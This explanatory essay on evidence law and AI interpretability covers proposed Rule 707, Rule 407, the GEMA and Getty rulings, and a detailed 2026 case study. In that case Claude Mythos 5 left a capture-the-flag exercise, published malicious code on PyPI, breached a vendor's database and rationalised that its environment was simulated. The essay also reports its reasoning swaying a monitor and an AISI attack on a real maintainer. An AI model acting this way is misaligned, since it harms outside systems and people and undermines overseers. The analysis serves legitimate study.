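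Models are much easier to test than people. An fMRI scan measured what Semrau believed in 2009, not what he had intended when he sent the bills. An expert who has the right checkpoint and transcript can examine a model's activations from the event itself. The expert can also measure how often the probe is wrong on that model in hundreds of similar conversations, whereas an fMRI examiner relies on averages from other people's brains. Both sides can test identical copies of the model, so an opponent excluded from the first experiment can run its own.

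Copying and rerunning also make it easier to manufacture a result. A third scan took Laken two weeks, but an expert can try another probe in minutes. If 20 independent probes each have a 5 per cent false positive rate, the chance that at least one flags an honest episode is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A judge should therefore ask how many tests the expert ran, and give more credit to an expert who fixed the method before seeing the disputed conversation.

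In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), which upheld a military ban on polygraph evidence, several justices worried that such evidence would take over the jury's job of deciding whether a witness is telling the truth. This objection is weaker for findings about a model, because the model will not usually be a witness and jurors don't have the experience judging a model's sincerity that they have with people. They therefore need expert help more than they did with Semrau. However, an expert on a model may have to defend the assumption that it had beliefs or intentions to detect, which nobody disputed in Semrau's case.

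### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rulemakers have considered a separate rule for AI evidence. Proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, would have applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for the time being. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that most commentators found "machine-generated" too broad, so the committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence and planned to consult technical experts.

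Proposed Rule 707 was not in force in early December 2026 and may never be. In June the committee's parent body sent it back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version was more than three years away. The committee met again in Boston on 15 October, beginning with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

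If the redraft became law, it would not affect most interpretability findings, because parties would usually present them through an expert, and Rule 702 already covers expert testimony. It would matter if a party tried to introduce an NLA description through a technician who had run the program but could not explain it. The redraft defines AI as a system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by humans. An NLA probably fits this definition, as does an AI agent that investigates another model. A probe arguably fits, since it predicts a label from a list of numbers. A bare record of activations probably does not fit, because it looks more like a log file.

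The redraft would require an expert anyway, except in exceptional circumstances. Under its accompanying note, judges would consider whether developers had validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others could reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opponent had access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, judges would usually find the result unreliable, unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that its error rate is low. This is a problem for NLAs because each uses two neural networks to explain another, and nobody can yet show a low error rate for what NLAs report about goals.

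Judges differ on how much explanation to demand. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* reports that Judge Richard Sullivan, a committee member, told a meeting that a machine may be reliable even when no witness can explain how it learns. He said courts could not then subject it to "the traditional Daubert analysis."

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead treat AI statements as hearsay, which courts exclude unless an exception applies. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reproduces his argument that existing rules work well for experts but leave a gap when an ordinary witness repeats what an AI told them, such as an employee who testifies that "the NLA said the model was hiding something." Furman's committee thinks the current hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI statements, because its remedy is cross-examination and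 nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

The people who produce a finding can be cross-examined, and in a criminal trial the defendant may have a constitutional right to cross-examine them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court restricted the use of one forensic expert to relay the statements of another who did not testify. If a researcher trains a probe and writes up the results for prosecutors, the prosecutors would be wise to call that researcher to testify, rather than a colleague who has only read the report.

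### Words that jurors may take literally

Rule 403 may be a greater obstacle than Rule 702, because interpretability researchers label features with words that suggest guilt. A juror who hears that a "deception" feature was active will probably think the model was lying, even though the researcher may have meant only that the feature tends to be active on stories about lying. The "guilt and shame" feature in Claude Mythos Preview was active while the model did something harmless, but a prosecutor who read out the label would give jurors a very different impression. NLA descriptions are riskier still, because they can sound like the model's own confession even though another network wrote them.

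Scientific language can make a bad argument more convincing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with irrelevant statements about the brain added. These statements made the bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to experts. Pictures may matter less than lawyers once feared. Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) found that adding a brain image to an article made it hardly any more persuasive.

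A judge can admit some of this evidence and exclude the rest. For example, the judge could admit a steering experiment but exclude the label and the NLA's prose. The expert could refer to "a score on a classifier trained to separate two sets of answers," and show jurors some of the honest texts on which the same feature is active. The redraft of Rule 707 suggests warning jurors that evidence is not reliable just because a machine produced it, and a judge can give that warning without a new rule.

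Developers, too, can mislead jurors with a statement like "We scanned the model and found no deception," which sounds conclusive but means little if the probe misses most lies. Under the reasoning in *Semrau*, a judge could also distrust a test that the developer designed alone and would not have disclosed if the result had been bad. A developer has a better chance of getting its result admitted if it invites the claimant's expert to help write the protocol.

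### Later fixes and Rule 407

After a harmful incident, a developer often retrains the model or adds a monitor. If the change would have made the harm less likely, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars claimants from using it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists so that people do not put off repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. If a chatbot company installs a probe to detect distressed children after a child dies, the family cannot use the probe in federal court to prove that the old design was defective.

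Claimants can use the fix for other purposes. If the company argues that nobody could have built such a probe, the family may introduce the fix to prove that the precaution was feasible. The company can avoid this by conceding feasibility. The rule also does not protect a fix made before the claimant's injury, so a second victim could rely on changes the company made after the first victim was injured.

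Courts generally distinguish a repair from the investigation that led to it. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), the Tenth Circuit held that a stress test done after a crash was not a remedial measure. By the same reasoning, Rule 407 would not protect a developer's interpretability study of an accident, even if it protected the retraining that followed. The rule therefore offers little reassurance to a company that is afraid to investigate, although it removes one reason not to act on the findings.

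State rules can be less protective. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's version does not apply to strict product liability. The company had replaced the aluminium in a vehicle's gearbox with stronger iron after the accident, and jurors could hear about the change. Families suing OpenAI in California under strict liability may therefore be able to use its later safeguards as evidence of a defect, while those alleging negligence cannot use them to prove fault.

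### GEMA, Getty and the contents of a model

Courts have already made findings about what is inside a model, though those findings concerned copyrighted works rather than goals. In November 2025, two European courts considered whether a model's weights contained copies of its training material, and reached different answers on different evidence.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that its models stored no particular texts, only what they had learned from the training data as a whole. The Munich Regional Court disagreed, because the lyrics had been in the training data and simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce them so closely and at such length that the judges ruled out coincidence. They concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics and that its weights therefore contained reproductions of them,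 even if nobody could locate them. The judgment was open to appeal.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" under English law because training it had involved copying, though it did not contend that the weights stored its photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith heard expert evidence on how the model worked and held that something that had never contained a copy could not be an infringing copy. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point. Getty did win a limited trade mark claim because some early versions of the model had produced images bearing its watermark.

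Neither court needed a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The Munich judges inferred the contents of the weights from the model's output, much as jurors infer intent from conduct, and the parties in London largely agreed on what the weights did not contain. The Munich reasoning would be harder to extend to a goal. A judge can compare a song with the model's output line by line, but a goal has no original text to compare with the model's behaviour, and several goals may fit that behaviour equally well. An expert's experiments would have to provide the evidence that the original songs provided in Munich.

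### Civil-law courts and regulators

Under section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, judges weigh all the evidence according to their free conviction and must give reasons for their conclusions. They would not normally hold a separate hearing to decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough to consider, and they often appoint the expert themselves. There is no jury, so they have less need to exclude a finding whose wording might mislead. A claimant under the new Product Liability Directive might therefore get an NLA description in front of a German judge quite easily, but the judge could still decide that it proves nothing.

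Regulators also have more freedom than American trial courts to admit evidence. The federal Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies receive "any oral or documentary evidence" in formal hearings, although they should exclude what is irrelevant or repetitive. Their orders must rest on reliable and substantial evidence. An agency can also act on a finding before it has to prove anything. The European AI Office could respond to a worrying probe result by asking the developer for documents or by running its own evaluation of the model, and then base its decision on what that evaluation found.

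## Weighing a real finding: the Claude Mythos 5 incident

In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 broke into a real company's database during a test that its instructions described as a simulation. Anthropic has since published several kinds of evidence about what the model took to be real, including readings of its activations. No known lawsuit relies on that evidence, but it is detailed enough to show how much an interpretability finding might add to a case.

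The test was a capture-the-flag exercise in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that builds such exercises for AI developers, supplied the environment. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look. But a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and by its thirtieth action the model had found credentials that got it online.

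In the exercise, the model read instructions for the fictional company's new developers to install a certain package from PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. No package of that name existed. The model decided to register the name, publish malicious code under it and wait for its target to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get an email address. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

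Around its 1,400th action, the model published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that scan new packages for malware. One system leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session timed out at action 1,881, while the model was preparing another malicious package.

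The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate incident from its own tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic first described the PyPI attack on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which stated that Claude "believed the package registry it was using to be part of the simulation." The post classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. But it also reported that, early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay." The model then decided that the internet was fake, partly because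 its computer's clock gave the year as 2026.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier confidence, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed." It now attributed the attack to biased reasoning and recklessness, but it had found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

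Anthropic ran more tests on the same transcript between July and September. An expert who testified in July that the model honestly believed it was in a simulation would have faced difficult questions about that testimony if cross-examined in the autumn.

### What the model wrote and answered

Anthropic's first account relied mainly on the chain of thought, which favours the model if a court takes it at face value. Anthropic later classified the model's reasoning about the output of each action. The model treated the output as part of a simulation 72 per cent of the time, ignored the question 27 per cent of the time, and clearly treated the output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1 per cent. At action 81, for example, it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet," but it reasoned its way out of that view at the next action.

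This evidence does little to settle whether the belief was sincere, because a model would write that it was in a simulation whether it was honestly mistaken or had adopted the idea as an excuse. Such reasoning can be persuasive. Anthropic's automated monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it read the whole transcript, but about half when Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results.

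Anthropic also tested the model's account by cutting the transcript off at many points and asking a copy of the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to upload the package, at about action 70, the copy acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package.

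The timing matters because criminal law generally requires the guilty state of mind to coincide with the act. Going by these answers, the model was most aware of the danger when it made its plan and least aware when it carried it out.

The answers also depended on who the model thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13 per cent of the time when asked an ordinary question, but 27 per cent of the time when the researchers described the answer as a private note. When it conceded some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56 per cent of these cases it then said the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7 per cent it stopped or limited what it was doing. The concession and the later claim of certainty cannot both be honest reports of the same belief. But the answers came from copies that Anthropic had interrupted, and the wording of a question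 could change the reply, so a court should not read them as a record of the model's thinking in the original run.

In another test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident without the earlier conversation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, compared with about 1 per cent in the original reasoning.

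That gap is less significant than it looks, because the copies were answering a direct question, while the original figure counts only what the model volunteered. The copies also had not read the prompt that ruled out internet access, which gave the model a good reason to think that what it saw was simulated. The 79 per cent is good evidence that the model could recognise the signs and that a careful observer would have taken them seriously, so it supports "should have known" much better than "knew."

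### Edited replays

The most useful behavioural evidence comes from replays. Anthropic returned copies of the model to chosen points in the transcript, edited what they had just seen, and let them continue. At action 67, just before the model committed to the upload, Anthropic added signs of a real system. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. In one replay it wrote that it was looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless."

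The researchers then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line in place, the model did not upload the package by the original route in any replay, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it.

If the model had known that PyPI was real and did not care, the notice should have made little difference. The result counts against the worst interpretation of its conduct. It does not prove that the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation, because a model using that belief as an excuse might also stop once the excuse was gone. The two experiments together suggest that the model would stop if it was certain the target was real but would carry on if it only suspected this.

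A similar test on Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in another of the incidents, had a different result. That model already accepted that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. Evidence of the company's age made no difference, but a banner stating that permission was refused cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company's site from about 69 to 23 per cent. Replays can therefore show which mistake a model's conduct depended on, which its explanations cannot establish.

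Mythos 5 also seems to have continued partly because it had already started. Anthropic ran replays with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

AISI found something similar when it investigated the incident in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a project run by a real software maintainer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during long tasks. After about four edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When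 the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Anthropic's notice may have been more effective than these edits because it was in the output the model had just received, while the edits were in a summary of past work. A claimant in a case about the PyPI attack might offer AISI's results as evidence of how the same product behaves. American courts generally admit evidence of other accidents only if those accidents are substantially similar to the one in dispute, and the developer could point out that AISI had intended its model to have internet access.

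### Readings of the activations

Anthropic also examined whether the model's activations matched what it wrote. One tool, the template lens or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large body of text. Anthropic applied it to sentences in which the model described its environment as simulated. The lens detected words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6 per cent of token positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched control, although the model had written no such words.

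The second result came from an NLA. In 234 actions the model's reasoning explicitly referred to the environment as simulated, and for 44 of them (19 per cent) the NLA's description indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic counted only places where the nearby text did not contain the word "real" or question the simulation, because the NLA's description might otherwise have repeated that text. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of Stripe, a payment company, while the NLA described a real one.

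For the third result, Anthropic took 2,430 follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, and ran the NLA five times on each. In 103 answers, about 4 per cent, at least three of the five runs showed signs of rationalisation at ten or more tokens. One description read "building a justification for continuing."

Anthropic points out that that phrase has a benign reading. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it probably would have continued the attack afterwards. The NLA may have described this text correctly without revealing a hidden motive.

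Anthropic tried to check this kind of signal on the internal research model responsible for another of the incidents. When researchers asked whether it would proceed against a target it knew to be real, the model answered no 225 times out of 300, but carried on with its task anyway in 210 of those answers. Ten of the 210 showed the rationalisation signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

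The check is weaker than it sounds. An answer that ends in stopping contains no argument for continuing, so even if an NLA only described the text, its output would contain no rationalisation. Anthropic also does not give the size of the comparison group. If the group was only the other 15 answers, a signal with the same underlying rate of about 5 per cent would be absent from all of them nearly half the time by chance.

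Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 readings inconclusive by themselves but says they weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That seems right, because NLAs produce made-up details and Anthropic reports no steering experiment showing that the supposed doubts affected what the model did. Anthropic has published the transcript, so anyone can check its account of the chain of thought, but outsiders cannot recompute the activations without the model's weights.

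Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. A court might reasonably prefer the replays. The dispute is about whether the model is honest about its own beliefs, and a replay measures what the model does when the evidence changes, without relying on what the model says.

### What the signals are worth

A likelihood ratio puts a number on "weak." Suppose the claim is that the model privately doubted it was in a simulation. Treat 11.6 per cent as the rate at which words of uncertainty register in a doubting model, and 8.2 per cent as the rate in a confident one. The ratio is

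11.6 ÷ 8.2 ≈ 1.4.

If the other evidence makes doubt and confidence equally likely, the finding makes the odds of doubt 1.4 to 1, which raises its probability from 50 per cent to about 58 per cent (1.4 ÷ 2.4). Even this increase is generous to whoever offers the finding, because the 8.2 per cent comes from a matched control, not from a run in which researchers knew that the model had no doubts.

A ratio of 1.4 would rarely decide a criminal case, but it could tip a civil one. If the other evidence put the probability of doubt at 45 per cent, the finding would raise it to about 53 per cent, just over the civil standard. A judge should hesitate to let a verdict depend on such a small and uncertain shift.

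The NLA's "this is real" signal cannot yet support this kind of calculation, because Anthropic has not published how often the signal appears when Mythos 5 is in a simulation and has good reason to think so. An NLA might also describe a convincing imitation of a checkout page as real. The rates in the first column below are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that a doubting model would produce the signal at the observed rate of 18.8 per cent.

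| Hypothetical rate in genuine simulations | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 | 79% |
| 15% | 1.25 | 56% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 43% |

The same 44 signals could therefore be fairly good evidence of doubt, almost no evidence, or slight evidence against it. Anthropic could find out which by applying the same NLA and counting rule to sealed exercises with an equally realistic imitation of the internet. The rationalisation signal needs the same kind of comparison. If 4 per cent of sincere answers in genuine simulations also produced it, the 103 answers would not be evidence either way.

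If each of the 44 signals counts as a separate piece of evidence with a ratio of 1.25, the calculation also has to include the 190 actions where the model called the environment simulated and the NLA gave no such signal. Each of those actions counts slightly against doubt. Including them turns even odds into odds of about 3.5 to 1. An advocate who multiplied only the ratios for the 44 signals would get odds of roughly 20,000 to 1.

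Even the ratio of 3.5 to 1 is valid only if the signals are independent. They aren't, because they come from one model, one NLA and one long transcript in which each step builds on the last. If the NLA tends to output "real" whenever a well-known company's website appears, it will make the same mistake on every visit. A witness who misread a number plate does not become more reliable by repeating the error 44 times. The three kinds of internal signal also overlap, so a court should not multiply their ratios either. More evidence would have to come from separate runs or from a method with different weaknesses.

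### Knowledge, wilful blindness and recklessness

No court can convict a model, but imagining a human in its place shows which mental state the evidence would support. Suppose a human security tester received the same instructions, did everything the model did, and left as much evidence of their thinking. The dispute would be about the tester's attitude toward one fact, that the systems were real.

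**Knowledge.** A prosecutor would start with the tester's reasoning. They noticed early that PyPI seemed real and understood that, if it was, publishing malware there would be an attack. Around the time they made the plan, they usually admitted when asked that it might affect real systems, and at other points they were more candid in private. They then spent hours looking for a phone number and the money to pay for it, which would be an odd requirement for an exercise. The NLA's descriptions would suggest that, beneath their stated reasoning, they had recognised where they were.

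The defence would answer that the tester's employer had told them there was no internet access. When asked at action 81 how likely it was that the target was real, the tester said 5 per cent, then lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent under questioning. They abandoned the original upload whenever somebody told them plainly that the system was real. Under the Model Penal Code, a person does not know a fact if they actually believe it does not exist, however foolish that belief is.

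The defence has the stronger argument. Admitting that an action *might* affect real systems is not the same as knowing that it will. The T-lens finding does not help the prosecutor either, because "probably" and "perhaps" indicate uncertainty. Only the NLA's "this is real" signal suggests knowledge, and nobody knows how often it is wrong.

**Wilful blindness** looks like a natural description of someone who explains away every warning. The tester never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and sometimes remarked that the next step would work either way. In AISI's separate investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they compared. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer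 was an AI because the project contained a file that any human using AI coding tools might keep there. Honest confusion would probably also produce some bad arguments that the maintainer was real.

But *Global-Tech* requires a subjective belief that the fact is highly probable, and deliberate action to avoid learning of it. A stated estimate of 5 per cent does not meet the first requirement unless the prosecutor can show that it was false. The second requirement fits badly because the doctrine deals with people who refuse to look at the evidence, and the tester kept looking at it and misreading it. The tester's failure to run tests may not have made much difference, since the internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and still reached the wrong conclusion.

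The prosecutor has a stronger case for recklessness, because the tester identified the precise risk in writing before taking it. Even a 5 per cent chance of planting malware on strangers' computers is substantial, and the only benefit was progress in an exercise. In the replays, the tester carried on about as often after acknowledging that the target might well be real, which strengthens the case. In its July account, Anthropic accepted that a human participant going to the same lengths as the model would probably have realised that the package was real.

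The best defence is that the tester may no longer have been aware of a risk when they published. Recklessness requires consciously disregarding a risk, and by then the tester almost never acknowledged one. If they had sincerely argued themselves out of the worry some 1,300 actions earlier, they may have been only negligent at publication. The prosecutor could reply that the decision to upload was already reckless, or that the tester still had doubts but no longer wrote them down.

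Internal evidence could matter most on this last point. Signals of doubt that continued until publication would suggest that the tester was still aware of the risk, while signals found only early in the run would help the defence. Anthropic reports only the total of 44 signals for the whole transcript, not when each occurred. On the current evidence, a civil court could reasonably find the tester reckless, but a criminal jury could still have reasonable doubt.

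Anthropic uses "recklessness" here to mean a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could lead to harm. As in its report on Claude Mythos Preview, the word is not an admission in the legal sense. Anthropic also describes the model's assessment of its surroundings as "negligent."

### What the record shows about Anthropic

Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew the internet was open until Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July. It found the first three incidents by the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. If that is accurate, nobody at the company knew that the model was attacking real systems, so the company would lack the intent that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires. The activation readings cannot establish that intent, because researchers made them only after the attack.

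A negligence claim would be much stronger, and it would hardly need evidence from the model's activations. In August, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its monitoring had not covered some evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments, where Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Checking that the environment was sealed would have taken little effort, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened in a sealed environment.

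The prompt is a harder example. In July, Anthropic thought it likely that the model would never have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated what was out of scope. The replays make this less certain, because a reminder that loses more than half its effect within three turns might not have restrained the model for 1,881 actions. A claimant who relied only on the missing instruction could therefore have trouble proving causation.

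Anthropic may also have had some warning. By its own account, it had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier safety reports. A transcript from January showed an earlier model reaching the internet from an environment built by the same partner, but nobody had recognised it as a warning. During training, human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated alerts about flawed exercises as false positives. These facts support an argument about what the company should have known. To prove recklessness, a claimant would need to show that an employee had connected such warnings to the risk of a real attack.

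Anthropic's most damaging admission is that it released a version of Mythos 5 trained without a few early exercises designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, for instance by rewarding it only if it accepted that a task was impossible. Anthropic says it also trained a version with these exercises. The released version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake.

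A claimant alleging a design defect would present the first version as a reasonable alternative design. An experiment supports this. Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such exercises. On a 1 to 10 scale of biased reasoning, where higher is more biased, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. But the broader set was not the one Anthropic had left out, and the experiment does not show that the version it rejected would have refused to upload the package. Anthropic could add that it had little evidence at the time that the exercises worked, and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. That would answer a claim of recklessness better than a claim of defective design.

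The revised account also changes what Anthropic would have to do next time. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such incidents, argues that a simple filter may be enough for a confused model, but that a model deliberately subverting its overseers will get around it. Mythos 5 seems to fall between the two. After September, Anthropic could not treat a similar attack as simple confusion, because it had published evidence that its model explains away signs of danger and that the model's reasoning can persuade an automated monitor. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that block such actions as they happen, and found that they reliably catch the behaviour.

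METR may publish an independent account. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents, and to employees whom Anthropic will permit to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks from about September, with an option to extend. Järviniemi and colleagues are also sharing AISI's transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR was not known to have published a report on either incident, and its November assessment of Anthropic was about the pace of research. With this access, METR could ask the employees who dismissed the training alerts what they understood at the time, which can't be learned from the model's activations.
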